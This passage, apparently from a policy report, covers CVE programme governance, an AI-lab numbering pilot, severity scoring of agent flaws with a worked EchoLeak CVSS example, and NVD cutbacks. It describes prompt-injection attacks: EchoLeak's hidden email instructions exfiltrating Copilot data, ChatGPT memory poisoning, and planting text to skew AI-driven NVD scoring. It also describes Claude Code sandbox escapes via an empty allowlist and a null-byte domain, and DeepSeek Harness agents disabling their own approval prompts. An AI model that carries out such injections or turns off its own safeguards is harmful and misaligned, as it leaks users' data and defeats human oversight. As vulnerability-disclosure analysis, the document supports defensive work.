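CISA replied in September 2025 with a paper on the programme's future. In it, CISA called for "conflict-free and vendor-neutral stewardship", said the data must remain free (CISA), and argued against privatising the programme (SecurityWeek). In the accompanying blog post, Andersen claimed that CISA had the right to lead the programme. Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program's 'Quality Era'* (2025) noted that the paper did not mention MITRE, which had managed the programme. The consultant and blogger Tom Alrich objected in *Thanks, but no thanks, CISA* that CISA did not run the programme.

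Alrich's objection is fair, but CISA controls the money. The 11-month extension was due to run out in March 2026. In January, board members learned that funding would continue after that, under a contract they were not allowed to see. The list avoided a second threatened funding lapse, but its continuity is hard to verify because even the board members, who write the programme's rules, don't know how long the money will last or what conditions come with it.

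### The proposal to write CISA's role into law

The proposal DiMolfetta reported in June 2026 was a planned amendment to the annual defence bill. A legal duty would make it harder for CISA to drop the programme by accident or to save money. It would not guarantee funding, which Congress approves separately, and it would tie the list more closely to one government.

CVE officials warned in August that rules set in law could limit the programme's ability to adapt, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That worry is reasonable, since the programme has yet to settle how to treat prompt injection.

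The amendment has progressed slowly. The House passed its version of the $1.15 trillion bill in July, largely along party lines, but the bill was stalled in the Senate, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists floor amendments numbered up to 320, none of which concerns CVE. The House did adopt a disclosure amendment that would stop the Pentagon from hiring providers that give early notice of vulnerabilities to entities in "countries of concern".

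The bill was still pending on 2 November, when banks and utilities were asking Congress to use it to renew a different cybersecurity law, which protects companies from liability when they share information about threats. A stopgap measure was keeping that law in force until 11 December (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*), so a programme written into law can evidently still depend on last-minute extensions.

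### The "Quality Era" framework

CISA's September 2026 white paper, a follow-up to its earlier strategy, identifies four dimensions of quality for the CVE programme. Starks lists them as transparent and effective governance, broad participation by the world's software community, infrastructure that supports the programme's work, and reliable content in CVE records. The programme had published more than 67,000 new CVEs by the middle of that month, and CISA argued that faster discovery of vulnerabilities exposes weaknesses in how the programme processes and coordinates them.

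It makes sense for a paper on data quality to cover governance, since the curl record was bad data that stayed on the list because of who controlled it. Still, the experts Starks interviewed doubted that the paper would change much. Brian Fox, of the software company Sonatype, welcomed the broad definition but wanted to see better data before believing in a new era. Alrich said the paper was as easy to support as "the flag, motherhood and apple pie" but left out the programme's biggest problem, which is that a large and growing share of new records has no machine-readable software identifier.

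Alrich's criticism is the most practical, because scanning software depends on these identifiers. NVD used to add them to most records, but it has cut back, so a record that arrives without one may never get one. The programme already knew about the gap. In May 2025 one of its working groups was preparing to discuss MITRE's proposal to add a common type of package identifier to the record format, according to the CVE Program minutes.

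Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck complained that the figures for many of CISA's suggested measures of success "simply aren't shared publicly", though they could be calculated today.

CISA also makes a questionable claim about its own record. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told Starks that CISA would keep leading the programme "just as we've done for more than 25 years without fail". But Congress created CISA in 2018, and Andersen had said only that it had sponsored the programme for "more than a decade". "Without fail" is also generous, because CISA renewed the contract in 2025 just hours before it was due to expire.

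### The pilot for frontier AI companies

AI companies now use their models to search other people's software for vulnerabilities, and they find more than the process for assigning CVE identifiers was built to handle. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets some of these companies assign identifiers to the vulnerabilities they find. The pilot is meant for "flagship AI organizations" and lasts six months, after which the programme will review it and decide whether to continue, change, expand or end it. The published rules do not list the participants. On 5 August 2026, the CVE Board described them only as organisations with significant capability and potential scale.

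A participating company has to follow the normal CNA rules and some extra ones. A person must validate each finding, and the company must supply evidence that others can reproduce. It must tell the supplier before going public and, where feasible, propose a fix, unless the supplier has said it does not want one. It should not assign a CVE identifier to a flaw that attackers could reach only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation. The programme also suggests questions the company could ask its language model, such as whether users could protect themselves by changing a setting.

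The rules also limit whose products a participant may number:

- If the supplier is itself a CNA, the participant must not assign a number.
- If the product's security policy names another CNA, the participant must work with that CNA first, unless its terms make this impossible.
- If the supplier is not a CNA, it can choose one to assign the number. The participant may assign and publish a number itself after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

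Three days is very little time for a volunteer who maintains a library at weekends. The rules ask participants to minimise the time a vulnerability is public without a fix, but they set no minimum embargo. A company in a hurry could therefore publish on the fourth day and argue that it had followed the rules, though a careful one would wait longer.

These limits also favour large suppliers. Google and Microsoft are CNAs, so a rival AI company can't use the pilot to assign CVE identifiers to flaws in their agents. It can do so for a start-up that is not a CNA. If the start-up is Chinese, it has to tell NVDB about the flaw within two days, so the Chinese government could know about it a day before an American company using the pilot is free to publish it.

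The pilot worried enough people that the board returned to it two weeks later. The board stressed again that participants work within the existing rules, and asked a small group to review scope, the handling of duplicates, credit and related concerns, then recommend changes or confirm that none were needed (CVE Board). The minutes, which the programme drafts with Microsoft's Copilot and then edits, do not record who objected or why.

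The argument over scope predates the pilot. In April 2025 the board was considering a rule that would require CNAs to check an open-source project's security policy before assigning a number, presumably because some had not been doing so. An AI company that scans thousands of projects could make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

Duplicate CVE records become more likely when several companies use similar models to search the same popular library for bugs. Two of them could find the same bug at about the same time and give it different numbers, and every company that tracks vulnerabilities would have to work out that the two records describe one flaw. According to the CVE Board, a working group of researchers has been testing a "dibs" system to speed up numbering for vulnerabilities that are already public. Letting companies claim a flaw before numbering it could also reduce duplicates,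 but not while the flaw is under embargo, because neither company can announce what it has found.

Credit matters most to independent researchers, who get jobs and bounties partly because their names appear on CVE records. A researcher who spent a month finding a bug could lose the credit to a company that can publish the record and whose model found the bug a day earlier.

### An AI company that numbers its own flaws

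The pilot mainly covers other organisations' software, although its rules are not entirely clear on this. The stated aim is to focus research on "frontier labs' products and applications that have achieved meaningful adoption". That could mean the companies' own agents, but the detailed requirements only make sense if the company and the supplier are different organisations. A company that wants to assign CVE identifiers to flaws in its own agent would normally become a CNA as a supplier, as curl did.

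A company that sells an AI agent and is also a CNA has a conflict of interest. It wants customers to think the agent is safe, and it gets the first decision on whether a reported flaw counts as a vulnerability. It could also publish late, or describe a prompt injection so blandly that readers miss how serious it is. Vendors of ordinary software have had the same conflict for years, but vendors of AI agents have more room to act on it because people still disagree about which flaws are inherent in the product.

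Organizations that assign CVE identifiers for their own products don't always issue fewer of them. The Linux kernel developers became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) in February 2024 and have since issued thousands of identifiers, reasoning that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable. However, they don't lose sales when the total rises, as a commercial vendor might.

The CNA rules limit the conflict by prohibiting CNAs from rejecting flaws because they involve AI and from imposing restrictive terms on reporters. Participants in the pilot also have a duty to give a number and a record to any publicly disclosed vulnerability that meets the CVE criteria, however minor it is.

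These rules work best when an outsider has found the flaw and is willing to complain. The largest gap, which the pilot does not close, is that the rules do little about flaws that the company's own staff find and fix on its own servers.

Appeals are not always independent. Google is the root for companies in its own group, so a researcher who disputes Google's decision about one of its agents has to appeal to Google before going to MITRE. Huawei has no such root, and a dispute about a Huawei product goes straight to MITRE. Huawei's decisions therefore get outside review one step sooner than Google's, but the reviewer is a US government contractor.

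A third party can assign the CVE identifier instead. GitHub assigned the one for the DNS flaw in Claude Code, so the formal decision was not Anthropic's. But GitHub normally assigns identifiers when a project's maintainers request them and starts from the text they write, so its decision was less independent of Anthropic than it looks. GitHub's owner, Microsoft, also sells a coding agent that competes with Claude Code. No evidence suggests that this affected the CVE record, which is clear about what went wrong.

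### Government agency or foundation

CISA's best argument for keeping the list is that a foundation's most likely donors are large technology companies, which also have the most vulnerabilities on the list. These companies could benefit without interfering with individual records, by favouring rules that let vendors reject more reports or by being slow to fund the staff who handle disputes. CISA has no products on the market and has to answer to Congress. AI strengthens this argument because the companies with the most to spend on security are also the ones asking for new powers to assign CVE identifiers.

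The foundation's supporters can point to April 2025, when a single sponsor nearly stopped paying for a service used worldwide, apparently without meaning to, and users in other countries had no say. Starks reported that some experts have questioned CISA's stewardship because of budget cuts at the agency. A foundation with twenty funders could lose one and keep operating. It could also publish its contracts and accounts, which would improve on the current arrangement, which board members can't inspect.

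The foundation has the better case on continuity, although it has never had to run the list. CISA is probably right about the influence of vendors, but a foundation could reduce it by limiting how much any company gives and how many seats vendors hold. The present board already includes many vendors.

Replacing CISA with a foundation based in the United States would have a limited effect on neutrality between countries, because the foundation would still have to obey American law. FIRST, the international association of incident response teams that maintains the CVSS scoring system, is an American nonprofit, and in 2019 it suspended Huawei's membership because of US export restrictions. A CVE Foundation could face the same problem with a Chinese AI company, even if nobody at the foundation were hostile to that company.

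### What a government could do, and what any has done

A US administration could misuse the list by ceasing to pay for it or by attaching conditions to the next contract. It could also press MITRE to remove a rival country's companies as CNAs, using the programme's existing procedure for decertifying CNAs and cancelling their unused numbers. As top-level roots, CISA and MITRE could also decide disputes in favour of American vendors.

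If a government had a CVE record rewritten or rejected, someone would notice, because thousands of organisations keep copies of the list and the programme logs every change in a public repository. A request for an identifier that MITRE left unanswered would be much harder to spot, because only the person who made it would know. A government could therefore do the most with the least risk by getting MITRE to ignore requests, and independent researchers who depend on MITRE for identifiers would be the most exposed.

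Other governments also have some influence. National agencies such as CSA write records and choose when to publish them. The Chinese government can't alter the list, but it regulates Chinese CNAs and could tell them to delay a record or play down a flaw.

No public evidence shows that any government has tampered with the CVE list in these ways. The worst documented failure is the near-lapse of 2025, which looks like bad administration. Huawei remained a CNA after the United States restricted exports to it in 2019, which is some evidence of American restraint. China's record with its own database, CNNVD, is worse, since Recorded Future caught its operators changing publication dates. That does not fully clear the United States, because tampering with the CVE list might consist of withholding numbers from requests, which would leave no dates to compare.

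## How severity is scored and what the scores miss in agents

Once a flaw has a CVE identifier, someone has to score its severity. Scores for the same flaw can differ widely, as they did in the Singaporean and Dutch advisories on SmarterMail. Agents are harder to score because CVSS, the usual scoring system, suits software that responds the same way each time it gets the same input.

### The CVSS formula applied to EchoLeak

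In June 2025 Microsoft published a CVE record for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, chats and files. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and called it EchoLeak. The attacker sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions, and the attack works even if the employee never opens the email. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material and follows the hidden instructions to put confidential text into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then sends that text to the attacker when it tries to load the image. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

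Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3. GCVE (2025) reproduces the vulnerability's record, which gives Microsoft's answers to the eight CVSS questions as a string of abbreviations called a vector. For example, "AV:N" means that the attack vector is the network. Each answer except the one for scope has a numerical weight.

| Question | Microsoft's answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: where can the attacker strike from? | Network | 0.85 |
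| Attack complexity: does success depend on special conditions? | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required: does the attacker need an account? | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction: must a victim do something? | None | 0.85 |
| Scope: does the harm spread beyond the flawed component's own authority? | Changed | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality: how much can leak? | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity: how much can the attacker alter? | Low | 0.22 |
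| Availability: how much can the attacker shut down? | None | 0 |

The calculation follows NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. The first four weights give a figure for how easy the attack is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The last three give a figure for the damage. Multiplying what each kind of harm leaves intact, and subtracting the result from 1, stops the total from exceeding 1:

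Base impact = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

Because Microsoft judged that the scope changed, the impact formula has an extra term, which slightly lowers the figure for the most destructive flaws and hardly matters here:

Impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.72

A changed scope also adds 8% to the total:

Score = 1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) = 9.29, which CVSS rounds up to 9.3

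If the scope had stayed the same, the impact would be 6.42 × 0.6568 = 4.22 and the 8% increase would not apply. The total would be 8.11, which rounds up to 8.2. One debatable answer therefore changes the score by 1.1 points, and other answers change it by about as much.

| Change to Microsoft's answers | Score |
|---|---|
| No change | 9.3 |
| Integrity: none | 8.6 |
| Scope: unchanged | 8.2 |
| User interaction: required | 8.2 |
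| Attack complexity: high | 7.5 |
| Scope unchanged and integrity none | 7.5 |

The last row shows the score NVD's analysts gave EchoLeak. They rated it "high", while Microsoft rated it "critical", the label for scores of 9 and above. Microsoft's higher score is surprising, since a vendor protecting its sales would be expected to give the lower one. Both ratings are defensible. Scope could count as changed because an outsider's email exposed files the outsider had no right to see, or as unchanged because Copilot already had permission to read everything that leaked. On integrity, the attacker controlled part of Copilot's answer but didn't alter any stored data.

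How to score user interaction is also arguable. News reports called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim did not have to click anything, but they did have to ask Copilot a question. CVSS version 3.1 offers only "none" and "required". Version 4.0, which the incident response association FIRST released in 2023, adds "passive" for victims who unknowingly help the attacker while doing something ordinary. This category fits EchoLeak well.

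Version 4.0 also drops the scope question. Scorers rate the harm to the vulnerable system and the harm to other systems separately. A lookup table that experts helped to rank replaces the simple formula. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the score starts from the worst case for threat and environment, and users can lower it if they know more. Scorers can also record extra facts, such as how well a system recovers after an attack, but these do not change the score.

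Version 3.1 already had an adjustment for threats. Microsoft's full vector records that nobody had shown working exploit code and that an official fix existed. These two facts lower the score from 9.3 to 8.1, but databases and headlines usually quote the base score.

### What the formula leaves out

The base score is supposed to reflect characteristics that are "constant over time", according to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*. But whether a prompt injection works varies with its wording, with chance and with the model behind the agent, which a vendor can replace without changing the product's version number.

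The CVSS metric closest to a success rate is attack complexity, which can be set to "low" or "high". Suppose an injected email works one time in twenty. A scorer might choose "high" because success depends on factors outside the attacker's control, which would lower EchoLeak's score to 7.5. But an attacker who sends a thousand such emails can expect about fifty successes, so "low" is also reasonable. Neither setting distinguishes an attack that works 5% of the time from one that works 40% of the time, although the difference would matter a great deal to someone protecting a single mailbox.

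**Permissions.** FIRST tells scorers to assume a reasonable worst case across different installations. This works tolerably well for mail servers, most of which do much the same job. But one company may run a coding agent in a sealed test environment while another gives the same agent access to its customer database, and both see the same base score. CVSS lets deployers adjust the score for their own circumstances. If a company's Copilot could reach only material whose loss would do limited harm, its EchoLeak score would fall from 9.3 to 7.2 before any adjustment for threats. But the company has to know what its agent can reach to make that adjustment, and many companies probably don't.

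Some agents keep notes between conversations. In 2024 Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, and that these would keep leaking the user's later conversations. Patching the flaw would not have removed instructions already stored. The CVSS base score doesn't measure how long the damage lasts or whether the patch undoes it.

EchoLeak chained several weaknesses. It got past a filter meant to catch injected instructions and a rule that removes suspicious links, then sent the data out through a trusted Microsoft address. Each weakness might have received a low score by itself, but Microsoft could score the whole chain because it owned all the parts. An agent that reads a ticket from one company's tool, looks up a file through a second company's connector and posts the result through a third may be just as exposed, but each company will score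 only its own part. CVSS lets scorers rate a chain as a whole, but someone has to notice the chain and take responsibility for it.

### OWASP's scoring system for AI

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for developers, has proposed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to cover some of these gaps. In a 2025 draft, the scorer starts with a CVSS score and then rates the agent on ten traits, including autonomy, use of tools, memory, unpredictability and interaction with other agents. Each trait gets 0, 0.5 or 1, so the agentic total also runs from 0 to 10. The formula is:

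AIVSS = (CVSS score + agentic total) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

The multiplier reduces the score when nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. For EchoLeak, for example, a scorer might give Copilot a full point each for unpredictability, opacity and use of context, half a point each for autonomy, tools, memory and planning, and nothing for the other three traits. The agentic total is then 5 and, with the multiplier at 1, the score is (9.3 + 5) ÷ 2 = 7.15. The same flaw in an agent given a full point for all ten traits would score 9.65.

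AIVSS is intended to capture additional risk, but it lowers EchoLeak's score by more than two points because it averages the CVSS score with a score for agentic traits. An AIVSS score of 7 is therefore not comparable to a CVSS score of 7, even though both scales run from 0 to 10. Averaging also raises the scores of trivial flaws. A bug that CVSS rates at 2 would score 5.5 in an agent with nine points of agentic traits, even if the bug had nothing to do with those traits.

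The ten AIVSS ratings describe the product, but a severity score should describe the flaw. So two flaws in the same agent get the same agentic total. Unpredictability counts toward that total, but the scorer still doesn't record how often the particular attack works. AIVSS could help a company decide which of its agents needs the most supervision. If it replaced CVSS in public records, scorers could disagree on ten more questions.

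### Predicting exploitation and deciding what to do

FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days, not how severe it is, using a statistical model trained on past attacks. Severity alone is a poor guide to this chance because attackers ignore most severe vulnerabilities.

On 16 November 2026, EPSS gave EchoLeak a 7.2% chance of being exploited in the next 30 days, higher than for about 94% of vulnerabilities. That is strange, because Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its servers some 17 months earlier. The score may reflect EchoLeak's fame, or real attempts that no longer work. EPSS probably also scores some agent flaws too low, because the sensors that detect attacks on ordinary servers are unlikely to pick up a malicious sentence in an email.

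Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon developed with CISA, produces a decision instead of a number. The user answers a few questions in order, following a decision tree to an instruction such as "track" or "act". CISA publishes its answers to three of the questions in CVE records. For EchoLeak, it reported no known exploitation, an attack that could be automated, and total technical impact. Users still have to judge how much the affected system matters to them, so two organisations can reach different decisions and both be right.

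That suits agents better than a single worldwide score, because the permissions a company grants can affect the decision. But SSVC also requires judgement. According to the change log in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), CISA first rated EchoLeak's technical impact "partial" but had changed this to "total" by 14 June, three days later.

### How often scorers disagree

The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) includes a small experiment on how consistently specialists score severity. Two of the office's three cybersecurity specialists independently scored each vulnerability in a random sample with CVSS 3.1. Of the 69 they were able to analyse, they produced the same vector for only eight, or 12%. An AI model was about as inconsistent.

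The report describes this as scores being consistent 12% of the time, which overstates the disagreement. The specialists had to agree on all eight answers to count as consistent, and different vectors can produce similar or identical scores. If disagreements on the questions were independent, a 12% match rate would mean that they agreed on roughly three-quarters of the individual answers. NIST also pointed out that its analysts get several months of training and that a colleague checks every score.

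Trained analysts disagree with vendors at a similar rate. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 09/13/2025* (2025) compares 40 records, each with eight answers. NIST and Microsoft agreed on 262 of the 320 answers, or 81.9%. If disagreements were independent, they would match on all eight answers for only about one record in five. EchoLeak, where they differed on two answers, was not unusual.

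### One OpenClaw flaw and its many judges

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own devices. Users can add "skills", and each skill can have its own settings. In February 2026 the project disclosed that OpenClaw copied some of these settings into its running process without checking them. Somebody who controlled the settings could change how the program or its helpers behaved.

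The project published an advisory on 27 February but had no CVE identifier for the flaw. VulDB, a vulnerability database and CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), assigned one on 12 March and credited one of its users with the report. GCVE (2026) gathers the resulting judgements in one entry.

| Who judged | What they concluded |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw project | Moderate; the attacker needs high privileges and can do limited damage |
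| VulDB | 6.3, medium |
| NVD | 8.8, high |
| CISA | No known exploitation, not automatable, partial impact |
| EPSS, in June 2026 | 0.1% chance of exploitation |
| CNVD, China | Medium |
| BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency | Medium, for a bundle of dozens of OpenClaw flaws |

VulDB and the project disagree most about what access the attacker needs at the start. VulDB wrote that someone could launch the attack remotely. The project wrote that the attacker must already be able to change OpenClaw's local settings, and it labelled the fix "defense-in-depth", meaning an extra layer of protection. If the project is right, the attacker already has most of the access they need, and 8.8 is much too high. But the project also classified the attack as coming over a network in its own vector, which doesn't fit its explanation.

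NVD scored the flaw 8.8 because it rated all three kinds of damage as high, while VulDB had rated them low. CISA's rating of "partial" is closer to VulDB's assessment, so two American agencies disagreed about the same flaw. VulDB's own scores also varied by CVSS version, from 5.3 under version 4.0 to 6.3 under version 3.1 and 6.5 under version 2.0.

For practical help, an OpenClaw user would do better to ignore the scores and read the project's one-sentence description of what an attacker needs. Scanning software can't reliably interpret that description, and it may rank the flaw by whichever score the software's maker chose to import.

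### NIST cuts back the NVD

NVD analysed the OpenClaw flaw four days after VulDB published it. A month later, on 15 April 2026, NIST announced that it would no longer routinely score a vulnerability that already had a score from its CNA. It also stopped trying to add product data and other details to every record, a process it calls enrichment. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* limits routine enrichment to:

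- vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to exploit, which NIST aims to enrich within one business day
- vulnerabilities in software that the US federal government uses
- vulnerabilities in "critical software", as a 2021 executive order defines it

Critical software includes programs that run with elevated privileges or have direct access to networking or computing resources. An agent that runs commands on a user's machine seems to fit, though NIST still has to decide in each case. The second criterion is less even-handed, because a Chinese agent that federal agencies are barred from using fails it however many people run it elsewhere, while an American agent with a federal contract passes. NIST has good reason to put its own government first, but the NVD is used worldwide, and users in other countries will get less from it. Anyone can email NIST to request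 enrichment, which it will provide "as resources allow".

In June 2024 the backlog stood at about 13,000 vulnerabilities, and NIST had promised to clear it by the end of September. The Office of Inspector General calculated that this would have required processing about 6,200 a month, and NIST had never processed more than 5,000. By the end of 2025 the backlog exceeded 27,000. In April 2026 NIST moved all backlogged vulnerabilities from before March to a category called "Not Scheduled". Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes NIST's Harold Booth as saying "our ability to keep up is just not there".

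The trouble started with lost funding and a lapsed contract. CISA paid nearly $3.8 million towards the NVD in the 2023 financial year, about half the database's budget, but did not renew the payment in 2024. NIST's contract for analysts then lapsed in February 2024. In May, CISA started its own enrichment programme, using the same contractor as NIST. The inspector general counted at least 21,000 cases in which the two agencies duplicated work. NIST did not use CISA's data until March 2025, partly because its system could not show which agency had done the work.

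Other organisations can mostly fill the gap in severity scores. Nearly 80% of participants in the CVE Program were supplying scores by August 2025, and CISA scores records that arrive without one. Product data is harder to replace. CISA stopped producing it in December 2024 because it took too long, so the NVD is the only US government source. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs its own database, and the OSV database covers open-source packages, but commercial scanners and audit rules still rely heavily on the NVD. ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026) recommends that NIST coordinate better with other agencies and rebuild trust among security specialists.

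The inspector general recommended that NIST do less independent severity scoring, which would free about $800,000 over two years. NIST lawyers objected that the law requires the agency to score vulnerabilities in open-source software. The inspector general replied that the law calls for "severity metrics" without requiring NIST to calculate a score. NIST officials also argued that independent scores were a check on vendors, who might score their own products dishonestly. The inspector general noted that NIST had provided no evidence of biased scoring.

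The recommendation makes sense for clearing the backlog, but the lack of evidence is a weak reason to give up the check, because finding that evidence requires second scores. $400,000 a year is a low price for them.

### Using AI to enrich records

NIST hopes to recover some of the lost capacity with AI. Its *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes V-etalon, a tool that helps enrich vulnerability records and that the agency plans to release publicly. According to NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026), staff were due in September to present early results from an AI agent workflow.

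In August 2026 NIST also published a request for information, with comments due by 13 October. It covered seven subjects, from how organisations fix vulnerabilities to what the NVD should become. ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) reports that one question was whether current severity scoring systems are adequate for an AI-driven environment. NIST also asked which tasks suit automation and which need human review.

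The project disclose.io, which promotes vulnerability disclosure, gave a detailed response in *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026). It warns that AI could present wrong product data as certain, miss vulnerabilities without anyone noticing, and learn errors from its own earlier output. It recommends that NIST publish error rates, label AI-generated fields, and give people a way to appeal.

It also points out that an AI system that reads CVE descriptions is open to prompt injection, because attackers can influence what the descriptions say. NVD analysts also read linked pages and search the web, so an agent doing their job would read a lot of text written by strangers. An attacker who had found a serious flaw could try to plant instructions that make the agent score the flaw low or leave out an affected version. Intelligence services would have an obvious interest in this. No public report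 shows that anyone has tried it on the NVD. A human check on each result would make such an attack harder.

CVE records can also describe flaws that don't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVE records based on one online code repository and found that AI had invented 54 of the flaws. The records still reached the NVD, and one had a score of 10. Calculating a score from a description doesn't establish that the flaw exists, so a faster NVD could end up scoring more fake flaws.

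NIST can't solve this alone, because the CNAs decide what goes into the records. *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* calls for structural changes to the whole CVE ecosystem, of which the NVD is only one part. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek wrote it on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute in response to the request.

### How a government could bend the scores

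A government could make a rival's agent look dangerous without inventing anything. When a scoring question has two defensible answers, its scorers could choose the harsher one for foreign products and the milder one for domestic products. With EchoLeak, two such choices account for the difference between a score of 7.5 and a score of 9.3.

Officials could also quote whichever version of CVSS gives the most useful number, or score flaws in foreign products within a day and those in domestic products within a month. Without changing the scores, they could adjust the rules about which products get attention. NIST's rule about federal software favours products that the US government buys, although nothing suggests that NIST adopted it for that reason.

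One record can't prove this kind of bias, since honest scorers often disagree. In the OpenClaw entry, the Chinese, German and VulDB ratings were all "medium" and the American NVD was the outlier, which could easily be chance. A fair test would use many records that both a government and another party had scored. For each record, a researcher would subtract the other party's score from the government's, then compare the average gap for domestic products with the average for foreign ones.

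The test would need around 400 domestic and 400 foreign records to have a good chance of detecting a bias of 0.3 points, if the gap between two honest scorers typically varies by about 1.5 points. There may not yet be enough scored flaws in Chinese AI agents. A large bias would show up with fewer records, and comparing the individual answers could reveal a habit, such as always judging that scope has changed when the vendor is foreign.

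American data suits this kind of test fairly well because CVE and NVD records include full vectors, the source of each score and dated histories. Outsiders can use those histories to see that CISA changed its assessment of EchoLeak. The CNVD entry for OpenClaw, as GCVE reproduces it, gives only the word "medium", so a researcher could compare the rating with others but not the reasoning behind it.

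There will be less American data, however, because NIST now adds a second score only when it notices a problem or someone asks. Those cases will be unrepresentative, since people ask about scores they already distrust. NIST could avoid this by rescoring a small random sample of each CNA's records every year and publishing the results, as it did with the 40 Microsoft records.

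## How agent flaws are fixed as reports multiply

SmarterTools fixed a flaw in its mail server, SmarterMail, by releasing a new build for administrators to install. An agent has more parts than a mail server, and its vendor can often choose which part to change. That choice affects whether users learn of the fix and whether the flaw can return.

### Where a fix can go

| Place | Can users see the fix? | Does the flaw get a CVE identifier? | Can anyone undo the fix? |
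|---|---|---|---|
| Client program | Usually, as a new version, though the release notes may not mention security | Often | Users can reinstall an old version unless the vendor blocks it |
| Vendor's servers | Only if the vendor announces it | Sometimes, at the vendor's choice | The vendor can, without telling anyone |
| Model's training | Only by repeating the attack | Rarely | The next model may lack the protection |
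| Tool or plug-in | Yes, if they read the tool's own notices | Often, under the tool's name | Yes, by going back to an older version |
| User's settings | Yes, because they make the change | Rarely | Yes, even by accident |

Flaws in client programs are fixed most like those in ordinary software. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* has a September 2026 entry on DeepSeek Harness, a client program whose agents could disable their own approval prompts by switching on full-access mode. The entry lists the fixed version, which users can compare with the one they have installed. Another entry from the same day describes a planted ChatGPT prompt that could copy a victim's Gmail data to an attacker through a cache on OpenAI's side. Only OpenAI can fix that cache, and users have no version number to check.

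Under its rules, OpenAI generally assigns CVE identifiers for flaws in software it distributes but not for problems on its servers (OpenAI, 2025). The rules cover flaws found outside the company's standard internal security processes, so a flaw that its own staff find and fix may never get an identifier. A vendor can choose to assign one even when customers have nothing to install, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak.

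OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its CVE rules. But it pays for some reports about model behaviour through a separate bounty, including reports that an attacker's text can hijack an agent, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*. A researcher can therefore report a flaw, get paid and see the company retrain the model without the flaw ever appearing on the public CVE list.

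### Why vendors reduce prompt injection without removing it

No filter reliably separates a user's instructions from a stranger's, so vendors train the model on examples that show which instructions to follow. More training makes the model follow the right instructions more often.

If training cuts an attack's success rate from 5% to 1%, an attacker who gets 100 independent tries still has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once, down from more than 99% before the fix. The fix helps someone whose agent reads a few web pages a week much more than it helps a company whose agents read thousands of strangers' emails.

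Vendors therefore also limit what an agent can do after it has been fooled. One way is to run it in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that credentials which never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a user, an attacker or a model that finds a "creative" path. But Willison notes that Anthropic had overlooked a way to smuggle data out through the company's own file-upload address, which the sandbox allowed programs to reach.

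### Two holes in Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code's network sandbox sends the agent's outgoing connections through a proxy on the user's machine, which blocks any address not on an approved list. The security researcher Aonan Guan reported two ways to bypass it, one in November 2025 and one in April 2026.

The first flaw was in the strictest setting, an empty list of approved servers, which was supposed to block all network access according to Anthropic's documentation. But the code applied the restrictions only if the list had at least one entry, so a user who approved nothing let the agent connect to any server on the internet. The fix took about one line of code. Guan was not the first to notice the flaw. Someone had raised it on GitHub three days earlier, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* credits another researcher.

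The second hole affected users who had approved a group of addresses, such as everything ending in google.com. An attacker could write an address that began with their own domain, followed by an invisible character called a null byte and then ".google.com". The gatekeeper checked the end of the address and let it through. But the part of the program that looked up the address stopped reading at the null byte, so it connected to the attacker.

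| | Empty list | Null byte |
|---|---|---|
| Guan's report | 21 November 2025 | 3 April 2026 |
| Fix in Claude Code | 26 November 2025, version 2.0.55 | 31 March 2026, version 2.1.88 |
| What Anthropic told users | A release note about "proxy DNS resolution" | No security announcement |
| CVE identifier | CVE-2025-66479, for the sandbox library only | None |

The dates for the null-byte flaw come from Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Silently Fixed Claude Code Null-Byte Sandbox Escape*, which traces it to 20 October 2025. Users who installed the November fix were therefore still exposed to a sandbox escape for another four months. Guan dates the second fix to version 2.1.90. According to the security company Penligent, Anthropic replied that its own team had found and fixed the flaw before Guan's report arrived. If so, Guan didn't prompt the fix, but that does not explain why Anthropic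 told users nothing.

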